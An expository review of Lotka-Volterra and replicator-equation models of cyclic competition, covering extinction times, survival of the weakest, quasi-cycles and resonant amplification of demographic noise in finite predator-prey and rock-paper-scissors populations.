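# Lotka-Volterra oscillations and coexistence in finite spatial populations of competing strategies

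## Lotka-Volterra equations, evolutionary games and the kinds of cycle

Lotka-Volterra oscillations are the alternating rise and fall of populations when one exploits the other, as predators do their prey. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently derived the pair of equations that bears their names. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into ecology in the 1970s, studies competition between strategies. A strategy here is a fixed way of behaving that an individual carries and passes on, and its success depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The two fields use much of the same mathematics and describe a similar pattern, in which one type spreads, its abundance helps the type that exploits it grow, and the first type then declines.

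Most of that mathematics assumes an infinitely large population, but in a finite one, chance can eliminate a strategy permanently. In an example from *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations* (2019), N people each favour rock, paper or scissors. Losers drop out, and newcomers take up the three choices in proportion to their current popularity. If chance removes the last rock player, no newcomer will pick rock again. Nothing then beats scissors, so the scissors players eventually eliminate the paper players. This outcome, in which one strategy has replaced all the others, is called fixation. It is an absorbing state, meaning that the process cannot leave it, because without mutation no other strategy can reappear.

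Chance eventually takes every such population to an absorbing state, so coexistence in a finite population can only mean that all strategies survive for a long time. The usual test is how the mean time to extinction, T, grows with N. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, distinguish three cases. Coexistence is stable if T grows exponentially with N, since only a rare, large fluctuation can then end it. It is unstable if T grows logarithmically with N, since the average dynamics already drive some strategy towards zero. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, trace the logarithm to exponential decay, because a number that shrinks at a constant rate per head takes a time of order ln N to fall from N to one. Coexistence is neutral in the intermediate case, where T grows as a power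 of N and only the accumulation of random steps leads to extinction.

When the population grows from 100 to 10,000 individuals, T doubles if it follows ln N, grows a hundredfold if it is proportional to N, and grows by a factor with more than four thousand digits if it follows the exponential of N. Over a short time, though, the three cases can look alike, because even unstable coexistence can last for several generations (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007, *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*).

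The certainty of extinction also depends on N staying constant. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) models two strategies that coexist under the deterministic equations, in a population that grows as a power of time. If growth is fast enough, some simulated populations never reach fixation, because random fluctuations weaken as the population grows.

### Predators and prey

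Let a be the density of predators and b the density of prey. In the notation of Mobilia, Georgiev and Täuber, in *Phase Transitions and Spatio-Temporal Fluctuations in Stochastic Lattice Lotka-Volterra Models*, the Lotka-Volterra equations are

da/dt = λab − μa

db/dt = σb − λab

Prey reproduce at rate σ and predators die at rate μ. In a well-mixed population, any individual can meet any other, and the product ab measures how often predators and prey meet. Each successful hunt, at rate λ, turns one prey into one predator, so the same term appears twice with opposite signs. Deterministic equations of this type, which hold for an infinite, well-mixed population, are called rate equations or mean-field equations.

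Both densities stand still at a = σ/λ and b = μ/λ. From any other mixture of the two they go round. To see why, divide each equation by its own density, which leaves λb − μ as the growth rate per predator and σ − λa as the growth rate per prey. Multiply the first equation by σ − λa and the second by λb − μ. The right-hand sides are now equal, and gathering both left-hand sides under one derivative shows that the quantity

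K = λ(a + b) − σ ln a − μ ln b

never changes. K is lowest at the steady state and rises without bound as either density goes to zero or to infinity, so every higher value of K belongs to one closed loop around the steady state. The population stays on the loop on which it started. Small loops take a time of about 2π/√(μσ), while the period of large ones depends on the starting point as well.

How far the prey later fall depends strongly on the starting populations. With all three rates equal to 1, the steady state is one unit of each species. If the predators start at that level and the prey start at twice it, the prey later fall to 0.41 units. If the prey start at four times the steady level, they fall to 0.08, and from ten times they fall to 0.00045. If a unit stands for 1,000 animals, the last figure is less than half an animal, yet the prey still recover in the equations.

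Mobilia and colleagues see no physical basis for the conservation of K, and small changes to the equations destroy it. The standard change is to limit the growth of the prey:

db/dt = σb(1 − a/ζ − b/ρ) − λab

Here ρ is the carrying capacity, the density at which prey without predators stop increasing, and ζ expresses how far predators take up room that young prey would need. The predator equation stays as it was. If λ is no greater than μ/ρ, the predators starve even among prey at full capacity. Above that threshold the two species have a steady state (a\*, b\*), with b\* = μ/λ as before, and Mobilia and colleagues use the function

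V = λ(b\* ln b − b) + (λ + σ/ζ)(a\* ln a − a)

to show that every orbit ends there. V is highest at the steady state, and along any orbit it changes at the rate (λσ/ρ)(b − b\*)², which is never negative. An orbit that closed on itself would have to come back to a value of V that it had left behind. Only with an infinite ρ does the rate vanish and the family of loops return.

The densities usually spiral towards equilibrium. Just above the threshold they return to it directly, but once λ exceeds (μ/2ρ)(1 + √(1 + σ/μ)) they overshoot and oscillate with shrinking amplitude. For σ = μ and ρ = 1, the direct return occurs only for λ between μ and about 1.21μ. The rate equations of this more realistic model therefore predict oscillations, but only damped ones.

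### Payoffs and the replicator equation

A game, in this field, assigns a payoff to an individual according to its own strategy and that of the individual it meets. The payoff matrix A lists these numbers, with aᵢⱼ for what strategy i earns against strategy j. A standard example is a contest over a resource, as Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, sets it out. Hawks fight until one side is hurt or gives way; doves threaten but retreat from a fight. If the resource has the value 2 and fighting costs 4, the payoffs are:

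| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

Let xᵢ be the share of the population with strategy i. The replicator equation makes the growth rate of each share equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)

(Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of strategy i in random encounters, and x·Ax is the population's average payoff. With a share x of hawks, hawks earn 2 − 3x and doves 1 − x, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). Hawks increase when they make up less than half the population and decrease when they make up more.

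The equation tracks only each type's share of the population. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive it from absolute numbers by letting each type grow at its own per-capita rate and then dividing its number by the total. Any growth rate common to all types cancels out.

### Hofbauer's equivalence

In 1981 the mathematician Josef Hofbauer proved that the replicator equation for n strategies and the Lotka-Volterra equations for n − 1 species have the same orbits. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the change of variables. Choose one strategy, the nth, as a yardstick and measure the others against it: yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ. The orbits of the shares then become the orbits of

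dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ), with rᵢ = aᵢₙ − aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ

The proof uses the quotient rule, which shows that the ratio xᵢ/xₙ grows at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ₙ, because the population's average payoff is subtracted from both growth rates and cancels. Substituting xⱼ = yⱼxₙ turns this difference into the Lotka-Volterra bracket multiplied by xₙ. This factor is the same for every species, so it changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path itself.

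The equivalence therefore preserves loops and spirals but not the time scale. The replicator population slows down, relative to its Lotka-Volterra counterpart, wherever the nth strategy is rare, so periods are not preserved. Numbers of individuals are not preserved either, since each yᵢ is a ratio and can become large merely because the nth strategy has become scarce. The theorem also relates two sets of deterministic equations, so two finite populations whose rate equations correspond in this way need not have the same fluctuations or the same time to extinction.

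Within those limits the result is useful in both directions. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (2025) uses it to carry results on coexistence over to an ecological model in which species interact only through their total biomass. In the other direction, the appendix to *The gradient flow of the polarization measure. With an appendix* (2015) lifts the predator-prey equations to a replicator equation. Reading the payoffs off Hofbauer's formulas, with a third strategy as the yardstick, gives this game:

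| | against a predator | against a prey | against the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator earns | 0 | λ | −μ |
| Prey earns | −λ | 0 | σ |
| Third earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predators displace prey, prey displace the third strategy, and the third strategy displaces predators. This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors, with the third strategy representing vacant ground. The classical predator-prey cycle and the rock-paper-scissors cycle are closely related in this sense.

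### How many strategies a cycle needs

Two strategies in a well-mixed population of constant size cannot cycle under the replicator equation. Their shares add up to one, so one share, x, describes the population, and the equation gives a single direction of change for each value of x. A cycle would require x to pass through the same value both rising and falling. Apart from the trivial case in which nothing changes, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three outcomes: one strategy dominates, the two settle into a stable mixture, or the winner depends on the starting shares. If the population size can vary, it becomes a second variable and the argument no longer applies, which matters later for cooperators and defectors.

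With three strategies, two shares can vary independently, so the population's state moves in a plane, where its path can circle a point without crossing itself. In rock-paper-scissors there is always one mixture in which all three strategies earn the same. If each strategy's payoff against itself is set to zero, the motion around this steady state depends on whether the product of the three winning payoffs is larger or smaller than the product of the three losses. If it is larger, every mixed population spirals into the steady state. If it is smaller, the population spirals outwards towards the states in which only one strategy is present. Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate the outward spiral with losses of 1 and wins of 0.55.

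Closed orbits occur exactly between the two cases. When wins and losses all equal 1, the average payoff is always zero and the equation for the first strategy is dx₁/dt = x₁(x₂ − x₃). Rotating the indices gives the other two equations. The product x₁x₂x₃ then stays constant, as K does for predators and prey. It reaches its maximum of 1/27 when the shares are equal and is zero whenever a strategy is missing.

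A small change in one payoff can stop these orbits from closing. The replicator equation with three strategies never has a limit cycle, an isolated closed orbit that attracts nearby orbits, so a three-strategy model with one must include something else, such as mutation or a variable population size.

With four strategies, the restriction no longer applies. Attracting cycles exist, chaos also appears in simulations, and a complete classification seems out of reach. For competing species in the corresponding three-species Lotka-Volterra equations, Hofbauer and So conjectured that at most two limit cycles could occur together, but others have since found examples with three and four. Bratus and colleagues treat a simple case with more strategies, the hypercycle, in which each type needs the one before it in a ring in order to replicate. The steady state is stable with up to four types and unstable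 with five or more, but even then no type dies out, so the shares must keep changing.

### Four kinds of cycle

Cycles in these models can look much the same on a graph of numbers against time. They differ in what follows a small disturbance.

| Kind | After a small disturbance | Size of the swings |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral cycle | The population stays on the new orbit where the disturbance put it | Depends on the starting point and on every disturbance since |
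| Limit cycle | The population returns to the old orbit, but ahead of or behind its former schedule | Depends on the rates, not on the start |
| Heteroclinic cycle | The population returns to a loop that joins the one-strategy states | Approaches the full range from none to all |
| Quasi-cycle | The population returns to a steady state, usually oscillating on the way, until the next disturbance | Depends on the rates and on N |

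*How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise* (Boland, Galla and McKane, 2008) clearly shows that a system can keep returning to an orbit without keeping regular time. It studies the Brusselator, a chemical reaction scheme with two varying substances, whose rate equations have a stable steady state for some reaction rates and a limit cycle for others. In the limit-cycle range, fluctuations across the orbit die away, but fluctuations along it add up like a random walk, so the oscillation keeps its size while its timing drifts. In the steady-state range, the numbers of molecules still oscillate because random fluctuations keep pushing the system away from the steady state. This is a quasi-cycle, which *Intrinsic noise and two-dimensional maps* (Parra-Rojas, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) describes as "sustained and amplified by the demographic noise".

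A single record of moderate length may not be enough to distinguish a limit cycle from a quasi-cycle. Varying N is more informative where an experimenter can do it, because in large populations the swings of a limit cycle stay the same size relative to N, while those of a quasi-cycle shrink relative to N as N increases.

A heteroclinic cycle has no fixed period. Near a state with only one strategy, the next strategy in the ring is rare, and the rarer it has become, the longer it takes to grow. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) shows that if the cycle is attracting, the time spent near a given state grows by a constant factor with every round. Robert May and Warren Leonard found this behaviour in the 1970s in equations for three competing species. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic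 stochasticity*, quote their verdict: "Biologically, the behavior (produced by the model) is nonsense." The objection is that each species comes closer to zero in every round and still recovers, whereas a population made up of whole animals would eventually die out.

### Chance and space

Demographic noise is random variation that arises because births, deaths and changes of strategy happen to whole individuals by chance. Dobrinevski and Frey include it by starting from single encounters. For example, a rock player meets a scissors player and turns it into a second rock player with a certain probability per unit of time. For a large number of individuals N, the shares follow the rate equations plus random terms of size 1/√N, which is roughly a tenth for 100 individuals and a hundredth for 10,000.

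The effect of this noise, which comes from the population's finite size, depends on the rate equations. It sustains oscillations that the equations predict will die away, but when they predict neutral cycles, it moves the population from orbit to orbit until one strategy's abundance reaches zero and the cycle ends.

The models so far let any individual meet any other. A lattice model places each individual on a regular grid and lets it interact only with its neighbours. In the predator-prey version of Mobilia and colleagues, a site holds one predator, one prey or nothing. Predators die at rate μ. Prey put offspring into empty neighbouring sites, predators replace neighbouring prey with new predators, and both can hop to an adjacent empty site. If we ignore all correlations between neighbours, so that the chance of finding a predator beside a prey is ab, these rules give the earlier rate equations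 with limited prey growth, with ρ = ζ = 1. The limit on growth now comes only from the shortage of empty sites.

In games on a lattice, individuals collect payoffs from their neighbours, and successful ones place copies of themselves nearby. Durrett analyses such games on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions, with payoffs that differ only slightly. On a large scale, the local share of each strategy spreads by diffusion and follows a replicator equation with an altered payoff matrix, so local interaction can change the game. He proves coexistence for several classes of three-strategy game, but not for rock-paper-scissors.

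In a spatial population, we must also distinguish local oscillations, in a strategy's share of a small region, from global oscillations, in its share of the whole population. If distant regions cycle out of step, their rises and falls cancel in the total, so global shares can stay nearly constant while local shares oscillate throughout the lattice.

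## Rock-paper-scissors in a finite population without space

In a well-mixed population, only demographic noise causes departures from the rate equations. In rock-paper-scissors, the effect of this noise depends on whether the steady state attracts nearby trajectories, repels them or does neither.

### The cyclic Lotka-Volterra model

Suppose that N individuals each have strategy A, B or C, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model, pairs meet at random, and the winner at once replaces the loser with a copy of itself:

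A + B → A + A, at rate α

B + C → B + B, at rate β

C + A → C + C, at rate γ

With a, b and c for the three shares, the rate equations are

da/dt = a(αb − γc)

db/dt = b(βc − αa)

dc/dt = c(γa − βb)

Besides the three states with a single strategy, there is one steady state, where a, b and c are in the ratio β : γ : α. Each strategy's share increases with the rate at which the other two compete. For example, A is common if B beats C quickly, because each of those contests replaces a C, which beats A, with a B, which A beats.

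The growth rates per head of A, B and C, multiplied by β, γ and α respectively, sum to zero, so the product aᵝbᵞcᵅ stays constant. The loops around the steady state are therefore neutral cycles. When all three rates equal 1, the product is abc, and a small loop takes 2π√3, or about 11, units of time. One unit is the time in which each individual has one encounter on average.

Every possible mixture of the three strategies is a point in a triangle. At each corner the population has only one strategy, and along each edge one strategy is missing. Loops near the steady state are almost round, while the outermost ones nearly follow the edges.

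### From orbit to orbit

Each encounter leaves N unchanged, but the product of the shares stays constant on average only in an infinite population. Let there be i individuals with strategy A, j with B and k with C, and let all rates equal 1. When an A replaces a B, the product ijk becomes (i + 1)(j − 1)k, a change of k(j − i − 1). Such replacements occur at a rate proportional to ij, so their contribution to the expected change is proportional to ijk(j − i − 1). The other two kinds of encounter contribute ijk(k − j − 1) and ijk(i − k − 1), with the same constant of proportionality. The differences between the counts cancel in the sum, which is why an infinite population follows a closed loop. The three −1 terms remain because each replacement changes the counts by a whole individual, and they make the expected product shrink by a fraction 3/N of its value per unit of time.

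In a single run, each encounter can move the population to a slightly larger or smaller loop. The rate equations don't return it to its original loop, because all loops are equally stable. It therefore wanders like a random walker on a plane, getting farther from its starting point on average, until it reaches an edge of the triangle and fixation follows.

In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2006), Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey study how long extinction takes. They start from the master equation, which describes how the probability of each population composition changes through single encounters. For large N, they approximate it by a Fokker-Planck equation, with one term for the average motion and another for the random spread around it. Near the steady state, a suitable choice of coordinates turns the loops into circles. The average motion then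 only carries the population around its circle, and the random part is diffusion, equally strong in all directions, with diffusion constant 1/(12N). A population that starts at the steady state has a mean squared distance from it of t/(3N) after time t.

Reichenbach and colleagues model extinction as a boundary that removes any population reaching it. The boundary is a triangle, but they treat it as a circle of radius R in the new coordinates, so the geometry does not give a single value for R. Their two estimates are 1/3 and 1/√3, and the average of these agrees best with their simulations. The mean time until the first strategy dies out is 3R²N, which is 0.62N for the average radius, and 0.33N and N for the two estimates. The proportionality to N follows from the diffusion argument, but the factor 0.62 depends partly on a choice of R guided by the simulations.

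Those simulations used populations of 100 to 1,000 individuals and 10,000 runs. When Reichenbach and colleagues plotted the probability of extinction against t/N, the curves for N = 100, 200 and 500 coincided. For 1,000 individuals, their formula gives an extinction probability of about 4% by time 100 and 83% by time 1,000. A population of that size circles the steady state up to about 57 times before it loses a strategy, and a population of 100 does so fewer than six times. The oscillations are irregular, but near the steady state their frequencies cluster around the value predicted by the rate equations. If the rates are unequal, the numbers change, but the time to extinction is still proportional to N.

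*Non-Markovian Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2024) briefly explains the factor N. Each replacement shifts the shares by 1/N, and a random walk with steps of that size needs about N² of them to cross the triangle. Since replacements occur at intervals of order 1/N, the total time is of order N. In *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations*, West and Mobilia (2019) let the carrying capacity switch at random between values, so that N fluctuates, and found that the mean fixation time still grew in proportion to the average population size.

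### Survival of the weakest

If all three strategies beat their victims at the same rate, each has a one-in-three chance of being the survivor. If the rates differ and the population is large, the strategy that beats its victim most slowly is the most likely to survive.

Suppose that A is the weakest in this sense, so that α is the smallest rate. B then loses little to A and keeps down C, the only strategy that can beat A. In the steady state, the share of C is proportional to α and is the smallest of the three. When the loops grow, C is usually the first to die out, leaving A alone with B, which A beats, however slowly. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) states that the weakest prevails "by favoring the spread of the predator of its own predator".

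Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, turn this into an estimate. They consider the outermost loop, which comes within one individual of an edge. If A is the weakest, C is missing at that edge. The distance to the edge where A is missing, counted in individuals, is about 2^(α/β − 1) × N^(1 − α/β), which grows without limit as N increases. For α = 0.25 and β = γ = 0.375, it is about 4 individuals when N = 100 and 17 when N = 10,000. Extinction at that edge takes that many unlucky steps in a row, while extinction at the nearest edge takes only one. If each such step has a probability of 0.7, the value Berr and colleagues use for N = 10,000, A survives with a probability of 57% in the smaller population and 99% in the larger. The formula assumes small differences between the rates and treats the probability of a step as constant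 along the loop. It reproduces the general form of the simulated results but not their details.

The outcome is different in very small populations. With one individual of each strategy, the first replacement determines which strategy survives. If B replaces C, there are two Bs and one A, and A must win. The probability that A survives is therefore β/(α + β + γ), and the strategy least often involved in a contest is the most likely to survive. In the simulations of Berr and colleagues, this "law of stay-out" holds roughly up to N = 20 and the "law of the weakest" above N = 100, with a gradual change in between. The starting point makes no difference unless it is close to an edge, because a large population cycles many times before it reaches the outermost loop.

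The rule applies only to loops of three strategies. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) derives it from a more general principle, that the prey of the prey of the weakest is the least likely to survive. That strategy is also the one that beats the weakest in a loop of three, but not in a loop of four, and some simulations contradict the general principle itself.

### When a win is worth more than a loss costs

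Neutral cycles require wins and losses to balance exactly, which real payoffs would rarely do. Claussen and Traulsen (2007), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, drop this requirement. In their game, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −s, so the payoffs balance when s = 1. The steady state, where all three strategies have equal shares, is attracting when s is below 1 and repelling when s is above 1.

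Individuals change strategy by a rule that Claussen and Traulsen call local update. In each step, a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability ½(1 + w(π′ − π)), where π is the individual's average payoff, π′ is the role model's, and w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0, payoffs have no influence, so all changes are random. Even when w is above zero, individuals sometimes copy a strategy that earns less.

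Let x, y and z be the shares of the three strategies. Claussen and Traulsen track H = −xyz to see whether the population moves outwards from the steady state, where H is lowest, towards the edges, where H is zero. Two effects change H.

The first effect arises because the population consists of whole individuals. In each step, an individual switches between strategies x and y, in either direction, with probability xy. Over all three pairs of strategies, such switches raise H by an average of 3xyz/N² per step, by the same arithmetic as for the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model.

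Selection works in the opposite direction if s is below 1. It changes each share by w/N times the right-hand side of the replicator equation, so xyz grows at w/N times the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the population average. The payoffs add up to 1 − s, and the average is (1 − s)(xy + yz + zx). Selection therefore lowers H by

(w(1 − s)/N) × xyz × (1 − 3(xy + yz + zx))

per step. Claussen and Traulsen then average over the whole triangle, with equal weight for every mixture. The average of xyz is 1/60, and that of xyz(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)) is 1/420. The average change of H per step is thus

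1/(20N²) − w(1 − s)/(420N)

The first term falls with the square of N and the second only with N, so the outward drift wins in small populations and the inward drift in large ones. They are equal at the critical population size

N = 21/(w(1 − s))

For w = 0.45 and s = 0.8, this gives a critical size of about 233 individuals. The critical size rises without limit as s approaches 1. It also depends on how individuals change strategy. In a linearised Moran process, where individuals reproduce according to how their payoff compares with the population average, the critical size is 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), or about 469 for the same values.

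The two terms before averaging explain why coexistence is likely in larger populations. The bracket 1 − 3(xy + yz + zx) is zero at the steady state and grows with distance from it, so selection pulls inwards more strongly further out. Noise pushes outwards everywhere. The two effects balance on a circle around the steady state, and the circle's radius shrinks as 1/√N. With w = 0.45 and s = 0.8, the circle lies about three quarters of the way to the nearest edge for N = 233, but only a little over a third of the way for N = 1,000. A typical fluctuation in the larger population therefore ends well short of extinction, and the oscillation that remains is a quasi-cycle.

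The change around the critical size is gradual, however. The critical size is calculated from an average that gives mixtures near the corners the same weight as those near the centre, while a real population spends more time in some mixtures than in others. Extinction times give a better idea of what the critical size means.

### How extinction time grows with population size

In *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, Schütt and Claussen (2010) simulated this game for s = 0.8, 1 and 1.2 under local update and two other rules, with 1,000 runs for each point. They measured time in single updates. N updates make one generation, in which each individual has on average one chance to change strategy.

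For s = 1, the first extinction came after a mean of 0.54N² updates, or 0.54N generations, regardless of the rule and the intensity of selection. This is close to the 0.62N of Reichenbach and colleagues. Both figures estimate the same quantity, because local update produces random changes at the same rate per generation as the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model, and when s = 1 selection only moves the population along its loop.

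For s = 0.8, the extinction time contained an additional factor that grew exponentially with N. Schütt and Claussen's approximate formula for local update gives an extinction time about 1.8 times that of the neutral game at Claussen and Traulsen's critical size of 233, and about thirty times at N = 1,000. Coexistence therefore becomes durable only well above the critical size.

Published extinction times differ for the case in which the steady state repels. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) gives a time of order N, while *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) gives one of order log N. They refer to different models. The review's claim, which has neither a derivation nor a reference, is about the May-Leonard model, in which a beaten individual leaves an empty place that a later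 birth fills. Topaz refers to replicator-type games with a fixed number of individuals, and takes the log N result from a 2010 review by Erwin Frey.

Topaz also tested it with three strategies: defending democratic institutions, disrupting them, and leaving disruptors unpunished while penalising those who confront them. He chose payoffs that make the steady state repelling, simulated local update, and recorded when the first strategy disappeared. The median time was 28 units for N = 1,000 and 66 for N = 100,000, or about 98 and 231 generations. In the neutral game, the first strategy would disappear after about 540 and 54,000 generations in populations of these sizes.

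One would also expect a logarithm. Noise first displaces the population from the steady state by an amount of order 1/√N. The repulsion then multiplies this displacement by a constant factor per unit of time, so the displacement takes a time of order log N to become large. After that, the population passes close to the corners, where the rarest strategy declines exponentially, which adds another time of order log N. This reasoning applies to any steady state that repels exponentially, including that of the May-Leonard model, so the order N given in the review is doubtful for large populations there too.

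In smaller populations, if the repulsion is weak, noise eliminates a strategy before the repulsion has much effect, and the extinction time grows roughly as in the neutral game. This may explain the third result in the literature, a formula that Schütt and Claussen suggest for s = 1.2, whose main term is proportional to N² updates, or N generations. In their weakest case, with w = 0.05, a displacement needs about 1,300 generations to grow by a factor of e, while noise alone ends coexistence among 1,000 individuals in about 540. They defend the N² term by pointing out that even the shortest path to extinction takes N/3 updates. That rules out an extinction time that falls towards zero, as they intended, but it is compatible with N log N updates, or log N generations.

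The long-run outcome depends on the model. Among the stochastic May-Leonard models that Barendregt and Thomas study, one ends with a single species and another with none, which is possible when the total number of individuals can vary. In a third, an extinct species can reappear, and the cycle continues indefinitely with a finite mean length. Topaz finds the same when individuals occasionally adopt a strategy at random. Among 1,000 individuals, disruptors returned to a majority every 24 units of time on average when one update in 1,000 was random, and every 519 units when one in 100,000 was. Without random adoption, most populations of that size had at most one resurgence.

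### Long coexistence before certain fixation

When the steady state is attracting, strategies can coexist for an extremely long time even though fixation is certain. The concept of a quasi-stationary state explains how both can be true. In *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems*, Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues (2020) trace the concept to the mathematician Akiva Yaglom, who asked in 1947 how a process is distributed after a long time if absorption is certain but has not happened yet.

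The time for which all three strategies coexist can be calculated from the one-step probabilities of moving between compositions that contain all three. The total probability of these compositions falls at each step, because some populations lose a strategy. In the quasi-stationary distribution, the probability of every such composition shrinks by the same factor λ per step. A population that has settled into this distribution therefore has the same probability, 1 − λ, of losing a strategy at each step, however long it has already lasted. If that probability is one in a million, the expected remaining time of coexistence is always a million steps, but the chance that coexistence lasts forever is zero.

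For rock-paper-scissors with s below 1 and a large population, the quasi-stationary distribution is concentrated around the steady state, with a width that shrinks as 1/√N. The population reaches this distribution long before it is likely to lose a strategy. In between, the rate equations give the right average composition but don't reproduce the oscillations.

The agreement is not always that good. Denisov and colleagues study a game between two populations, each with 100 or 200 individuals and two strategies. One population wins when the strategies match and the other when they differ. The average of the quasi-stationary distribution lies exactly at the steady state of the rate equations, where both strategies are equally common. But the distribution has a local minimum there, surrounded by a ring of higher probability, and the simulated populations circle the steady state along this ring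 and seldom visit it. They interpret this motion as a noise-induced limit cycle around a marginally stable steady state.

The concept is less useful for the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model, because the time a population takes to spread over the triangle and the time it takes to reach an edge are both proportional to N. A larger population lengthens both times by the same factor, so there is no long period of settled coexistence between them.

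## Predators and prey in finite populations and on finite lattices

Demographic noise, the randomness of individual births and deaths, can sustain predator-prey oscillations that die away in the rate equations with limited prey growth. This noise has no rhythm of its own, but McKane and Newman, in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (2005), attributed the cycles to resonance, the effect that makes a swing go higher when pushes match its rhythm.

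### Five random events

Their model has N places, each of which holds one predator (A), one prey animal (B) or nothing (E). N counts places and not animals, so the numbers of predators and prey can vary separately. The population is well mixed, and five events can change it:

| Event | Rate |
|---|---|
| A prey animal reproduces into an empty place: B + E → B + B | b |
| A predator dies: A → E | d₁ |
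| A prey animal dies of other causes: B → E | d₂ |
| A predator eats a prey animal and reproduces: A + B → A + A | p₁ |
| A predator eats a prey animal without reproducing: A + B → A + E | p₂ |

Let f₁ be the share of places with predators and f₂ the share with prey. Two places drawn at random hold a predator and a prey animal with probability 2f₁f₂, because either can come first. Adding up the gains and losses from all five events gives the rate equations:

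df₁/dt = 2p₁f₁f₂ − d₁f₁

df₂/dt = 2bf₂(1 − f₁ − f₂) − d₂f₂ − 2(p₁ + p₂)f₁f₂

(In the list of transition rates that McKane and Newman print, p₁ and p₂ have changed places, but their rate equations agree with the reactions.) Prey can only reproduce into empty places, which limits their growth. The equations therefore have a stable steady state, at

f₂\* = d₁/(2p₁) and f₁\* = (2bp₁ − bd₁ − p₁d₂)/(2p₁(p₁ + p₂ + b))

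McKane and Newman simulate an example with b = 0.5, d₁ = 0.1, d₂ = 0, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1. Prey then occupy 0.1 of the places, predators occupy 0.409, and the rest are empty. After a disturbance, the shares spiral back to these levels, with each cycle about a third as large as the one before.

The simulations used 3,200 places and 500 separate runs. The average over all runs followed the rate equations almost exactly, with a few shrinking oscillations and then constant shares, but a single run kept oscillating strongly. These oscillations cancel out in the average because the runs are not synchronized, so at any moment some are near a peak and others near a trough. Equations for the average shares therefore cannot show such cycles, even if every individual population has them.

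### Equations for the fluctuations

At the steady state with 3,200 places, about 131 predators die and about 131 are born in one unit of time. Because these events are random, each count typically varies by about 11, the square root of 131. In general, the random part of a change is of order √N animals, or a share of order 1/√N. McKane and Newman therefore write the share of predators as f₁ + x/√N and the share of prey as f₂ + y/√N. They substitute both expressions into the master equation and sort the terms by powers of N.

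The largest terms give the rate equations. Near the steady state, the next largest give two linear equations for the fluctuations:

dx/dt = a₁₂y + η₁

dy/dt = −a₂₁x − Γy + η₂

Here the coefficients a₁₂ = 2p₁f₁\*, a₂₁ = 2(p₁ + p₂ + b)f₂\* and Γ = 2bf₂\* are all positive. In the example they are 0.409, 0.22 and 0.1. In the first equation, extra prey make predators increase. In the second, extra predators reduce the prey, and extra prey also slow their own growth by using up empty places.

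The terms η₁ and η₂ are the demographic noise. Their values at different moments are uncorrelated, so they are white noise, which contains all frequencies in equal strength. Their strength depends on the total rate of events. In the example, predator births and deaths each occur at a rate of 0.0409 per place, so η₁ has strength 0.0818. Prey births and losses each occur at a rate of 0.0491, so η₂ has strength 0.0982. The two terms are negatively correlated because a predator is born only when a prey animal dies.

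The rate equations don't determine the strength of the noise because they include only the difference between gains and losses. Faster births balanced by faster deaths would strengthen the noise without changing that difference.

### Resonance without tuning

Eliminating y from the two linear equations gives

d²x/dt² + Γ dx/dt + Ω₀²x = noise, with Ω₀² = a₁₂a₂₁

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction Γ and a randomly varying force. Without the force, friction would soon stop the motion. A regular push keeps the weight oscillating strongly only if the push is close to the weight's natural frequency. White noise contains all frequencies, so the population responds strongly to the part of the noise near its own natural frequency and weakly to the rest.

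The power spectrum P(ω) measures the mean squared strength of the fluctuations at each frequency ω. For both species it has the form

P(ω) = (α + βω²)/((ω² − Ω₀²)² + Γ²ω²)

where α and β depend on the noise and on the coefficients. For predators in the example, α is 0.0139 and β is 0.0818. The denominator is smallest at the resonant frequency

ω₀ = √(Ω₀² − Γ²/2)

which is √(0.09 − 0.005), or about 0.29. This corresponds to a period of 21.6 units of time, a little over twice the mean lifetime of a predator. The spectrum of the predators rises from 1.7 at zero frequency to 23.8 at resonance, about 14 times as high. For prey the same ratio is about 29. The formula agrees closely with the spectrum that McKane and Newman obtained from their 500 runs.

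A resonant frequency exists only if Ω₀² is greater than Γ²/2. The rate equations oscillate on their way to the steady state if Ω₀² is greater than Γ²/4, so a very heavily damped oscillation may not produce a resonance. In the example, Ω₀² is 18 times the value needed for a resonance.

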